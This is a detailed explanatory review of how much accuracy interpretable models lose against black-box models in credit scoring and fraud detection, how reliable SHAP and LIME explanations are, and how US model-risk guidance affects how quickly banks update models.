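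Kanziga and colleagues also applied the hybrid to surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The models predicted who had a bank account, so their accuracy (0.854 for logistic regression, 0.873 for XGBoost and 0.869 for the hybrid) is weak evidence about lending. The more useful finding is that the hybrid gave opaque, ML-driven predictions to rural people 18 percentage points more often than to urban people, and to people with at most primary schooling 32 points more often than to those with more. A lender that used a hybrid might owe everyone the same quality of reasons but find them harder to give to some groups.

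### How short can a model get?

An interpretable model can still be too long to read. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with an equation that multiplies all of a borrower's variables together, each raised to a fitted power. They then simplified it step by step and tested each version on held-out data across five random splits. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects what share of the people a model flags default. Random guessing scores the default rate on this measure, unlike on the AUC.

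| Version of the model | Lending Club loans | Taiwanese card holders |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.380 |
| Fewer variables | 0.885 | 0.377 |
| Fewer variables, direction of each effect only | 0.642 | 0.381 |
| Points for yes-or-no conditions | 0.329 | 0.303 |
| Random guessing | 0.101 | 0.221 |

Dropping variables barely reduced predictive performance, even though the loan equation shrank from 42 variables to about seven. Turning each variable into a yes-or-no condition reduced performance a lot. The second result is weak evidence against scorecards, because Lumadjeng and colleagues deliberately fixed each cut-off at the median instead of searching for good ones, and they allowed only two bands per variable. Bücker and colleagues' scorecard used up to five bands and lost little predictive performance.

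The high scores on the Lending Club loans are also misleading because the variables include the total interest received and the size of the last payment, which a lender learns only after making the loan. The scores show how much performance that equation loses when it is simplified, but not how well any version would judge applicants.

Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed the versions to 34 people with relevant backgrounds, using a loan model and a fraud model. Those who worked in finance or risk chose the direction-only rule in 57% of their assessments, and AI researchers chose a points-based version in 72% of theirs. The sample is small, so this is only a hint that the traditional scorecard may not be the format finance staff find most useful.

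### Lenders' own data

Public datasets are small and old, and lenders care about money as well as ranking borrowers by risk. One comparison, which Schwartz and colleagues cite as evidence for EBMs, addresses both problems. Researchers used more than 50,000 one-year credit exposures from a leading trade credit insurer. The borrowers were European companies with assets above €1 million, so the results may not carry over to consumers. The researchers trained the models on 2019 data, plus some earlier defaults, and tested them on 2020, 2021 and 2022.

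They also applied the European Central Bank's requirements for models that banks use to calculate their capital, which include at least seven distinct grades for borrowers who have not defaulted. A random forest produced only four, and a support vector machine and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, produced five each, so the researchers excluded all three. The random forest and the support vector machine are black boxes, but the reason for excluding them was unrelated to explainability.

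For the rest, they simulated lending €100 to every company that a model graded as safe enough. Each company paid a price based partly on the model's own estimate of its risk, and the lender lost 45% of what a defaulting company owed. The most profitable model was a small neural network. Its annual return was 15 to 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than that of the best interpretable models, or €1.5–2 million a year on €1 billion of lending. Those models were an EBM and GAMI-Net, which uses neural networks to learn one curve per input. The neural network's lead over older interpretable models such as logistic regression was about 25 to 30 basis points, or €2.5–3 million.

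These are the most concrete figures for the cost of explainability in lending, but they are doubtful for several reasons. The study picked the best black box after seeing the returns, which favours whichever model was lucky. The black box it picked, a neural network, had one of the lowest AUCs. XGBoost had the highest, closely followed by the EBM, and the results showed no sign that models with a higher AUC earned a higher return. Without the neural network, the cost of explainability fell to zero. When the simulated lender accepted only the safest grades, GAMI-Net came first. The simulation also assumed that every company would accept any price the model set, so a model could profit by overestimating risk, although the study capped prices to limit this.

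One result favours interpretable models more clearly. The researchers forced the EBM's and GAMI-Net's curves for ten variables to move in the direction credit experts expected, so that, for example, higher retained earnings always meant lower risk. This made the models easier to defend and did not reduce AUC or returns.

Black-box models may also reduce the capital banks need. Schwartz and colleagues report that Alonso and Carbó, in work for the Bank of Spain, found that machine learning could cut capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. The international Basel rules require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and banks with approved internal models calculate that part from their own risk estimates. The requirement rises more slowly than the risk, so separating safe borrowers from risky ones more accurately lowers the total.

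Suppose a weak model gives two credit card customers a 5% risk of default each. Under the Basel formula for cards, if the bank loses 80% of the balance on default, it needs €7.79 of capital per €100 lent. If a better model puts one customer at 1% and the other at 9%, the bank needs €2.45 for the first and €11.23 for the second. The average is €6.84, or 12% less, even though the expected number of defaults is the same.

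A model that spreads its estimates too widely would produce the same saving without predicting any better. This is one reason supervisors want to understand the models used to set capital requirements. The European Banking Authority advises banks to avoid overly complex models for this purpose when a simpler one gives similar results.

The largest gap in AUC comes from a consumer lender. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network had 0.792. The neural network's approval rate for a disadvantaged group was 0.58 of the rate for other applicants, compared with 0.67 for logistic regression. One correction raised the neural network's ratio to 0.84 and lowered its AUC to 0.765,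 which left it both fairer and better at ranking borrowers than logistic regression.

### Why the gaps differ

*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) adds a comparison on four public datasets of 1,000 to 112,915 borrowers. It uses nested cross-validation, which keeps the test borrowers out of both training and tuning. The table lists its average result with the others, including the credit-file test by Blattner and colleagues. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures where the studies give them.

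| Comparison | Interpretable model | Black box | Black box's lead in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues, Lending Club | EBM, 0.674 | XGBoost, 0.669 | −0.006 |
| Schwartz and colleagues, Lending Club | Logistic regression, 0.665 | XGBoost, 0.669 | 0.003 |
| Davis and colleagues, FICO data | Additive model, 0.810 | Neural network, 0.814 | 0.004 |
| Blattner and colleagues, US credit files | Logistic regression, 0.863 | Boosted trees, 0.867 | 0.004 |
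| Ballegeer and colleagues, four datasets | Logistic regression, 0.783 | XGBoost, 0.837 | 0.054 |
| Kanziga and colleagues, Taiwanese cards | Logistic regression, 0.719 | XGBoost, 0.775 | 0.056 |
| Alcarva, digital lender | Logistic regression, 0.734 | Neural network, 0.792 | 0.058 |

The AUC gaps between interpretable and black-box models fall into two clusters, one near zero and one just above 0.05. In every comparison in the second cluster, the interpretable model is a logistic regression. A modern additive model would satisfy a mandate just as easily, so a mandate may reduce accuracy by less than these gaps suggest. Researchers did test an additive model on the FICO, Lending Club and trade insurance data, and its AUC was close to the best black box's or better. It is not known how much of the 0.05 gap an additive model would close on the other data.

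The gap also depends on the kind of data, though the number of variables is a poor guide. Blattner and colleagues found almost no gap with 518 variables per person. Credit bureaus have already summarised most of a borrower's history in measures such as the share of a credit limit in use, which leaves fewer patterns for a complex model to detect. The Taiwanese file instead lists six months of bills, payments and late-payment records. A model that can combine them might detect, for example, that a customer's bills are growing while her payments shrink. The theory predicts a larger loss with data like this.

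The effort researchers put into each model also affects the result. Bücker and colleagues prepared the variables by hand for their scorecard but not for the challengers, which favours the scorecard. Ballegeer and colleagues tuned every model but entered numerical variables linearly in the logistic regression, whereas a lender building a scorecard would normally divide them into bands. The gap they report is therefore probably larger than the one a careful lender would see. With only four datasets, their difference between XGBoost and logistic regression was also not statistically significant.

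None of these tests shows how well a model would predict repayment by applicants the lender refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Training only on accepted applicants can also make a model learn misleading patterns. Bücker and colleagues give the example of loans with a co-signer, a second person liable for the debt. If lenders mostly asked for a co-signer when the applicant looked weak, loans with co-signers will default more often. A model trained on these loans may then raise an applicant's score when she removes her co-signer, even though that makes the loan riskier. A scorecard and a black box can both learn this pattern and still look accurate on past loans, but an analyst who reads the scorecard will see points deducted for having a co-signer and can correct them.

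The model that ranks borrowers best may not be the most profitable. Ballegeer and colleagues also trained versions of their models that account for the cost of each mistake. Lending to a defaulter costs 75% of the loan, so mistakes on larger loans cost more. They measured "savings", the share of costs a model avoids compared with approving or refusing everyone, whichever is cheaper.

| Model | AUC | Savings |
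|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.783 | 0.343 |
| Logistic regression, trained on costs | 0.750 | 0.431 |
| XGBoost | 0.837 | 0.475 |
| XGBoost, trained on costs | 0.803 | 0.491 |

Training on costs lowered both models' AUCs and raised their savings. Cost-trained logistic regression closed two-thirds of the gap in savings between ordinary logistic regression and ordinary XGBoost, and it is still a weighted sum that an analyst can read. The differences in savings across all the models were not statistically significant, so the result is only suggestive. Still, a lender worried that an interpretable model will perform worse might gain more by training it on costs than by switching to a black box.

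### Keeping the black box and adding reasons

A lender can also keep its black-box model, with no loss of accuracy, and use SHAP to produce the reasons for a refusal. Those reasons may not be good enough to satisfy the law.

SHAP measures how much each item of an applicant's data changes the predicted risk when the items are revealed to the model one at a time. Since the order matters, it averages the changes over every possible order. In the two-question example, an applicant who moved house but did not change jobs has a risk of 30%, compared with an average of 20%.

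| Order of revealing | Effect of "moved house" | Effect of "did not change jobs" |
|---|---|---|
| House first | 0 | +10 points |
| Job first | +10 points | 0 |
| Average | +5 points | +5 points |

A refusal notice based on these averages would list "recent house move" and "no recent job change" as equal reasons. That is accurate but incomplete, because it does not tell the applicant that only the combination counted against her, or that someone who had both moved house and changed jobs would be as safe as someone who had done neither.

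Closely related variables cause another problem, because SHAP may divide their importance between them or, as Schwartz and colleagues note, give one a positive contribution and the other a negative one. Suppose heavy debt adds 12 points to an applicant's risk and her short credit history adds 5. If the model has three similar measures of debt, SHAP might give each 4 points, and her credit history would appear as the main reason. A lender could group related variables before ranking them, but it would have to decide which ones belong together.

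LIME is less exact, partly because it learns from similar cases that are invented. Davis and colleagues checked 5,000 of these invented people against 12 rules that must hold in the FICO data. For example, nobody can have more accounts that have been 90 days overdue than have been 60 days overdue. The average invented person broke 2.6 of the 12 rules. When Davis and colleagues changed LIME to respect the correlations between variables, the average fell to 2.0, and the simple model's fit to the neural network, measured by R², rose from 88% to 90%. Both versions therefore still relied partly on people who could not exist to describe the network's behaviour.

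Even if a method explains a model correctly, its explanations may change when the model is retrained. Ballegeer and colleagues retrained each of their models 25 times on different samples of borrowers, at default rates from 1% to 30%, and explained the predictions for the same 300 people each time. They then measured how much each variable's contribution varied relative to its average. For example, a variable that added 4, 5 and 6 points in three rounds would have a variation of 0.2.

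The reasons produced by SHAP and LIME became less stable as defaults became rarer. SHAP's became especially unstable when fewer than 5% of borrowers defaulted, as in many real loan portfolios. The reasons were also less stable for the cost-trained models at every default rate, so a lender that adopted one of these models for its higher savings might find it harder to give consistent reasons.

This experiment measures the stability of explanations, not their faithfulness. Two models trained on different samples may score an applicant for different reasons, and their SHAP explanations should then differ too. Ballegeer and colleagues also averaged their main results over four types of model, including logistic regression, so the results do not show how much of the instability comes from black boxes. A scorecard's points would also shift if a lender rebuilt it from a new sample. But once the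 lender has fixed the points, anyone can check the reasons for a score by adding them up.

A dishonest lender could also exploit post hoc explanations. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a model that discriminates, for example against women, but whose SHAP and LIME explanations look harmless. Supervisors who rely on these explanations would need access to the model itself to catch the discrimination.

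Few studies measure both a model's accuracy and the quality of the reasons given for its decisions. *Performance, Fairness, and Explainability in AI-Based Credit Scoring* (2026), a review of 43 studies from 2020 to 2025, found that researchers mostly treat these subjects separately. Lenders therefore cannot yet look up how often a black-box model explained with SHAP would give an applicant the wrong main reason.

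The kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is easier to check. For 99% of the people in their test group, Davis and colleagues found realistic changes to the applicant's data that would turn a refusal into an approval. The lender can verify each suggested change by running the changed data through the model. This check works for any black-box model and needs no approximation, but it confirms only what the current model would do, and the lender may have replaced that model by the time the applicant reapplies.

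## Fraud detection: what interpretable models lose, and whether explanations help analysts

Interpretable models probably lose more performance in fraud detection than in credit scoring, where additive models did about as well as black boxes wherever researchers tried them. The evidence on fraud is thinner, though, and many published comparisons use tests that make every model look better than it would perform in a bank.

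Fraud is rare, and banks learn about it late. When a cardholder disputes a payment she didn't make, the reversal is called a chargeback. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a fraud model built for the payments company Ant International, notes that chargebacks can arrive months after the payment. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar delay in business banking. Banks let customers spend a deposited cheque the next business day, although a domestic cheque can take five business days to clear and a foreign one thirty. The most recent payments, which show the newest tactics, therefore have the least complete labels.

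The useful signals often lie outside the payment itself. A thief may switch cards after a refusal, or try the same shop again within minutes, and each attempt can look ordinary on its own. Links between accounts also matter, such as many accounts sharing one device. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Visa's network, points out that a type of merchant can look unremarkable overall but behave differently in one location. This is the same problem as the house move and job change, but on a much larger scale, because Visa's network has more than 800 merchant categories and 230 location codes, which make over 184,000 pairs.

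### Why accuracy misleads

If 1% of the people applying for bank accounts are fraudsters, a bank that flags nobody is 99% accurate and catches no fraud. A useful model can score lower than that. On a public benchmark, LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, caught 25.2% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest applicants. Suppose it did the same with 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 were fraudulent:

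| Policy | Frauds caught | Honest applicants flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Use LightGBM | 252 | 990 | 98.3% |

A flag raises accuracy only if it is more likely than not to be right, but few banks need to be that sure before they check a customer. This model is worth using if a missed fraud costs more than about four times as much as a false alarm.

Accuracy can also make a large benefit look small. If 3.4% of payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 28% of the frauds and wrongly flags only 0.167% of honest payments has an accuracy of 97.4%, compared with 96.6% for flagging no payments.

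This is why fraud teams compare recall at a fixed false positive rate. The system in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) sets its false alarm rate in advance, then re-estimates its threshold from recent scores to maintain that rate as payments change. *FairGBM* (2022) used data from a large European bank and allowed the model to block at most 5% of honest applicants. Ant International instead limits interventions to 0.5% of all payments. Recall figures are comparable only when the limit and the data are the same.

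### Rules against boosted trees

The best-known public test is the Bank Account Fraud benchmark, which Jesus, Pombal and colleagues introduced in *Turning the Tables* (2022). They built it from eight months of online applications to a large consumer bank. Some applicants had used stolen or made-up identities, planning to use up the credit line and disappear. To protect real applicants, the researchers added noise to the records and trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce records that another cannot tell from real ones. The published dataset contains a million generated applications with 30 variables each, and between 0.85% and 1.5% are fraudulent, depending on the month.

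Researchers are meant to train on the first six months of data and test on the last two. One version of the benchmark simulates fraudsters learning to avoid detection. In that version, variables that help identify fraud in the first six months stop helping in the last two, and LightGBM's performance dropped sharply. Jesus and colleagues' main results compare 100 settings of LightGBM, so they don't show how much performance an interpretable model would lose.

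Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on that in *RIFF*. They used the benchmark and 3.5 million real transactions from a private source, 7% of them fraudulent, and tested on later periods than they trained on for both. They also used the file of Taiwanese card holders that Kanziga and colleagues used, but with a random split. The interpretable models were single decision trees grown by CART, sums of several small trees (FIGS), and sets of if-then rules. Their own method, RIFF, turns each branch of a tree into a rule. It then repeatedly adds the rule that is right most often on the cases that no earlier rule covers, until the set reaches its limit on false alarms.

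The table shows the share of frauds (defaults in the last column) that each model caught while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers.

| Model | Bank Account Fraud | Real transactions | Taiwanese defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 25.2% | 53.1% | 8.4% |
| Sum of small trees (FIGS) | 21.0% | 39.4% | 6.7% |
| Single tree (CART) | 16.0% | 31.5% | 6.3% |
| Rules taken from the single tree | 18.4% | 36.2% | 13.9% |
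| Rules written by experts | – | 15.8% | – |

On the real transactions, the best interpretable model caught 14 fewer frauds in every hundred than LightGBM, a loss of about a quarter. On the benchmark, the loss was about a sixth. The experts' 13 hand-tuned rules did far worse than any learned model. A bank that replaced them with learned rules would gain about 20 percentage points of recall and could still read every rule. Another version of RIFF caught 38.2% of the frauds with an average of only 3.4 rules.

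In the credit column, the short rules beat LightGBM, the reverse of the fraud result. This is the only comparison here that runs the same methods on both tasks, and it suggests that interpretability reduces performance more in fraud detection. However, the test file had only about 6,000 people, and a 1% limit allows roughly 47 false alarms, so chance could have strongly affected the result.

The gaps measured on the fraud data may be too large. Martins and colleagues trained the trees and rules on 10% samples of the training data, and they mention no such restriction for LightGBM. They also limited the trees to 50 splits. The benchmark may favour LightGBM, because Jesus and colleagues chose its variables partly by how much LightGBM models relied on them. But the noise and invented records in the benchmark may have blurred intricate patterns that a black box could have found, making the gap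 there too small. That might partly explain why the gap was larger on real transactions.

Martins and colleagues did not test an additive model, but *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli, 2026) tests one on 284,807 European card payments, only 492 of them fraudulent.

| Model | AUC | Share of flags that were right | Share of frauds caught |
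|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | 0.983 | 91.7% | 76.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.977 | 80.6% | 82.2% |

Fazel and colleagues conclude that the EBM outperformed the other models, but the models made different numbers of false alarms. At their rates, the EBM would catch about 375 of the 492 frauds with 34 false alarms, and XGBoost would catch about 404 with 97. Neither is clearly better, because whether catching 29 more frauds is worth 63 more false alarms depends on the bank. The EBM also chose the 18 variables that every model used, which gives it an advantage.

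An additive model such as the EBM is interpretable only if its inputs are, and the bank that released the file had converted 28 of the 30 variables into abstract mathematical combinations to protect privacy. The EBM can show that "V14" contributed most to a fraud score, but nobody can tell what V14 means.

### Random splits and invented data

Fazel and colleagues split the payments into training and test sets at random. This is normal in machine learning, but it makes the test too easy for fraud detection. If a thief makes five payments in an hour with one stolen card, a random split will probably put some in each set, so the model is tested on a fraud that was also in its training data. The training data can also include tactics that first appeared after some of the test payments were made.

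Fraud models can score much lower on data from a later period. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) tested a random forest on Elliptic, a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions. Its AUC fell from 0.977 on the validation data to 0.853 on the later test period. Average precision, which reflects how many of the flagged transactions are illicit, fell from 0.925 to 0.537, partly because illicit transactions became rarer. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026) found that studies of a related dataset often ignore time when splitting it into training and test data, and report high scores as a result.

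Several recent comparisons have this weakness. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) found that tree models clearly beat linear ones on a public file with 20,663 frauds, but it used a random split. Tree models can memorise a particular thief's habits more exactly than linear models can, so the split may exaggerate their lead. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026) also used random folds. Its rules caught every fraud, but fewer than 5% of their flags were correct, compared with 85% for boosted trees. Rules set that loosely do not represent interpretable models well.

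Artificial frauds can inflate a model's test results. *Prediction of bank transaction fraud using TabNet* (Prashanth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.39% accuracy for a neural network, using data balanced with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial frauds by blending real ones. If a blended fraud is in the training set and one of its originals is in the test set, the model has been trained on information from the test set. The accuracy figure is also of little use to a bank, because at the 1–2% fraud rate the paper describes as typical, a model that flagged nothing would score at least 98%.

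Xu and colleagues tested their cheque-fraud system, which combines XGBoost with two other models, only on synthetic deposits. Under stable conditions it did about as well as XGBoost alone, even though they weighted the three models by their performance on the test data, which favours the combination. Tests on synthetic data can check whether a system works as designed, but they can't measure how much real fraud it would catch.

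### Models that read sequences and links

Boosted trees may no longer be the best-performing black-box models for fraud detection. In *FraudTransformer*, Aminian, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the type used in chatbots on payments and online sessions at the bank HSBC. It reads up to about 500 of a customer's recent events in order, along with the time between them. On a later test period, it had a higher AUC than logistic regression, XGBoost and LightGBM. The researchers had removed so many legitimate cases that about 43% of the test set was fraudulent. If they removed those cases at random, the AUC should still hold, but the share of flags that are correct would be much lower in a real bank.

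Han and colleagues tested a fraud model on live payments at Ant International. They first trained it on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories to match the early part of each history to a summary of what happened next. They then adjusted it to each business using the few labels available. In one business, the model adjusted with 76 labelled frauds beat the same kind of network trained from scratch on all 732. In live use, chargeback losses were 37.7% lower than under the previous XGBoost-based system, with the same limit on interventions.

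Both studies compare black boxes with other black boxes or with simple baselines, so neither measures what a modern interpretable model would lose. They suggest that a bank limited to interpretable models might miss gains beyond those in the comparison by Martins and colleagues. But someone who knows what to look for can turn a sequence into an ordinary variable. For example, a scorecard could add points for "a second card tried on this device within ten minutes". Han and colleagues' summaries consist of 24 numbers that people defined, including how often the card or device changes. It is unclear how much of the sequence model's gain a scorecard could recover from numbers like these.

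More complex models don't always perform better. Graph neural networks, which combine information from linked accounts or payments, had a reputation as the best models for Elliptic. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) found that a random forest that ignored the links did better once the test prevented leakage of future information. Each transaction had few neighbours, often a mix of licit and illicit, and illicit transactions were 39 times rarer late in the test period than in training. The paper limits its conclusion to this dataset. Its test may still contain leaks, since *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* reports finding them in Elliptic's original variables.

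### How the loss compares with credit

The loss from using an interpretable model is probably larger in fraud detection than in credit scoring, as the theory predicts for rich data. The evidence that experts' rules do much worse than boosted trees is fairly strong, since the gap on real transactions was 37 points of recall. The evidence that the *best* interpretable model does worse is weaker, because it comes mainly from one short paper that used one private dataset and one synthetic one and tested no additive model. Feedzai, a fraud detection company, employs some of the researchers behind both that paper and the benchmark. Testing an EBM on a later period of real payments, at a fixed false positive rate, would be more informative than testing on another random split.

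In practice, mandates reduce fraud detection performance by less than these gaps suggest, because the AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category and few other rules require a fraud model to be interpretable.

### Do explanations help the people who review alerts?

A bank might still add explanations to a black-box model by choice, because they could help analysts decide faster or better. Two trials tested this with the same three professional analysts and real transactions from a large online retailer. The retailer's model, a random forest, automatically approves payments that look safe and rejects very risky ones, and analysts review the rest.

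*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used 1,300 of these uncertain payments, chosen so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 from the transaction details alone and 200 from the details and the model's risk score. For the other 900, they saw both of these and the six variables that most affected the score, according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method made for tree models.

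| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| The same, with LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| The same, with SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |

With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy was no better than chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the explanation groups did not differ from the score-only group by a statistically significant margin.

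In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argued that the earlier trial was too unlike the analysts' real job. Only 15% of the payments analysts normally review are fraudulent, and accuracy depends on that share. An analyst who catches 30% of frauds and wrongly rejects 12% of honest payments is 59% accurate if half the payments are fraudulent, but 79% accurate if 15% are.

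The new trial kept the real fraud rate and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they normally can. Each of its seven groups had 500 payments. In two groups, analysts saw fake explanations, which listed either random variables or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

The researchers also measured financial losses. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a wrongly rejected honest payment as 0.8 times its value, which allows for customers who pay another way or never return. They divided the total by what perfect decisions would have earned.

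| What the analysts saw | Seconds per payment | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 79.2 | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 51.3 | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| The same, with SHAP | 67.3 | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| The same, with LIME | 57.7 | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| The same, with random variables | 56.3 | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% |
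| The same, with irrelevant variables | 62.2 | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score again saved time, about 28 seconds per payment, mostly because analysts sent fewer cases to a senior colleague. The trial counted each of those referrals as ten extra minutes. This time the score also improved accuracy, but revenue barely changed because the improvement came from reducing false alarms, which cost little. Accuracy is again a poor measure, since approving every payment would have been 85% accurate.

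The analysts were slower with explanations than with the score alone, and the researchers found no significant improvement in any measure of their decisions. Real explanations did about as well as fake ones. The analysts could still tell them apart, since they reported more confidence in decisions made with real ones.

The trial was too small to rule out that explanations did harm. Each group of 500 payments would contain only about 75 frauds, so the drop from 49% to 38% of frauds caught with SHAP amounts to about eight payments. The groups also came in a fixed order, in which SHAP was the first explanation and the fake ones were last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as the trial went on, which would make them look slower with SHAP than with the fake explanations.

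These results cover one kind of explanation, a list of influential variables, in reviews that take about a minute. In interviews, the analysts said they would prefer an interface that displayed the relevant details prominently, or context such as the outcomes of similar past cases. Explanations might save more time on harder cases. Xu and colleagues report that a cheque alert can take up to twenty minutes because staff must check images one by one and search several old systems. Wang cites a study in which explanations designed around investigators' needs made them more efficient.

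No larger trial with professional fraud analysts appears to have followed. Both trials tested after-the-fact explanations of a black-box model, so they don't show whether analysts would do better with a model they could follow directly, such as the 3.4 rules that caught 38% of frauds.

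## How quickly deployed models can be changed

Thieves keep changing their tactics, so the amount of fraud a model stops over a year depends partly on how quickly the bank can change the model. The evidence from banks supports only a narrow version of the claim that explainability mandates slow these changes. Supervisors' expectations about testing models have delayed some changes, including changes to rules that anyone could read.

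### From a new tactic to a changed model

Suppose thieves start testing stolen cards by making several small payments to one delivery address. A bank has to take six steps to get its model to catch this.

| Step | What the bank does | What an explainability duty adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices that losses are rising or that more flags are wrong | Nothing |
| Labelling | Waits for customers to dispute payments | Nothing |
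| Retraining | Fits the model to recent payments | Little, unless the duty rules out the bank's preferred type of model |
| Validation | Asks people who did not build the model to test it and examine its design | Documents and tests that show how the model works |
| Approval | Asks a manager or committee to accept the results | Time for them to understand an unfamiliar model |
| Release | Installs the new version and resets any cut-offs that depend on its scores | Where customers are owed reasons, a check that the reasons match the new model |

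Suppose it takes 60 days to get labels for a new fraud tactic, 2 to retrain the model, 30 to validate it, and 4 to approve and release it, and that ten of the validation days are spent showing how the model works. The new model is then ready on day 96, or on day 86 without the explainability work. How much the ten-day delay matters depends on how long thieves keep using the tactic.

| Tactic lasts | Days of protection with the explainability work | Days without it | Protection lost |
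|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 0 | 0 | – |
| 120 days | 24 | 34 | 29% |
| 2 years | 634 | 644 | 2% |

These figures are invented, but similar ones would give the same result. A short delay does the most harm when a tactic lasts only slightly longer than the bank takes to respond. The longest wait in this example is for labels, and explainability rules don't affect that wait. An analyst who spotted the pattern in the first few complaints and wrote a detection rule by hand could protect customers much sooner.

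A lender waits a year or two to learn who defaults, so ten more days of validation make little difference. A recession can suddenly make an old credit model inaccurate, but the lender can raise its approval cut-off immediately without changing the model.

### The American guidance of 2011 and 2021

The main American rules on testing bank models come from bank supervisors rather than consumer law. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on "model risk", the harm a bank can suffer from a wrong or misused model. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter to its examiners. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, adopted it in 2017.

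SR 11-7 was an explainability mandate that required firms to show they understood their models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. The full text, reproduced in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), called for evidence supporting all the choices made in building a model, including its theory, assumptions and calculations. The agencies did not ban black boxes, but they treated complexity as a source of risk and wanted more rigorous validation for complex models.

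The guidance also affected how quickly banks could deploy or change a model. Banks were to validate a model before its first use, normally using staff with no stake in the result, and review it at least once a year. They were also to validate material changes. When a bank adjusted a model, it was to compare the old and new versions' forecasts with actual outcomes and reconsider the change if the new version did no better. If data were too scarce for a full validation, a bank could still use the model, provided it documented the gap and added other controls.

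In April 2021 the agencies issued the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (Federal Reserve SR 21-8), which covers models for detecting money laundering. American banks must watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the government. The models they use resemble fraud models, since criminals try to avoid both. The agencies recognised that these models might need quick adjustments as criminals changed their behaviour. A bank could make less significant changes without revalidating the model, or revalidate only some of its components. Simple tools that flag transactions on a single factor, such as wire transfers above a certain value, probably did not count as models. The agencies also stressed that the guidance did not have the force of law.

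### What banks said about delay

On the same day, the agencies asked the public how the guidance was working for these systems. They noted that some bankers had reported substantial delays in updating the systems, and asked for examples.

The American Bankers Association (2021) replied that several bankers were unsure which changes counted as material and, under pressure from supervisors, delayed or dropped changes to avoid the wait. Banks need to adjust their sanctions-screening systems as often as daily. If such a system counts as a model, the bank must assess even a replacement of the sanctions list. Examiners also often wanted a new system to run alongside the old one for six to twelve months or longer. The association proposed testing new systems on past data instead, which would take less time.

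The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents the largest banks, said that members had substantial delays if they treated most of their anti-money-laundering tools as models and validated them before use. It attributed the delays partly to testing, preparing documents and educating validators. An explainability duty requires roughly the last two, but the institute did not estimate how much of the delay they caused. Members also found it hard to switch off rules that produced very few useful reports, because someone might object that this reduced the bank's coverage.

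One of the American Bankers Association's examples suggests that opacity was not the main problem. A bank's monitoring system had about 60 rules, and examiners treated the whole set as one model and expected the bank to validate every rule, which the association called a time-consuming analysis. Each rule was presumably easy to read already, so a mandate that pushed the bank towards interpretable models would not have helped. The bank would have saved time if the examiners had not classed the rules as a model.

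The two letters are also weaker evidence than they look. Both come from lobby groups that wanted more freedom for their members. Neither reports how many banks had delays or how long a typical change took, or separates work on explanations from other testing. At least one regional bank told the American Bankers Association that it had no delays, because its validators could keep up. The association itself said the guidance had worked well for ten years, and asked for examples and clarifications rather than a rewrite. The Bank Policy Institute said its members accepted that the guidance could improve credit models, and its complaint concerned tools that have to change quickly.

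Self-reports also can't show whether a delay did harm, because a bank that postpones a change seldom knows whether it would have worked. According to the American Bankers Association, no banker could name a problem that the extra layers of review had found. The reviews might have been useless, or developers might have been more careful because they expected their work to be reviewed.

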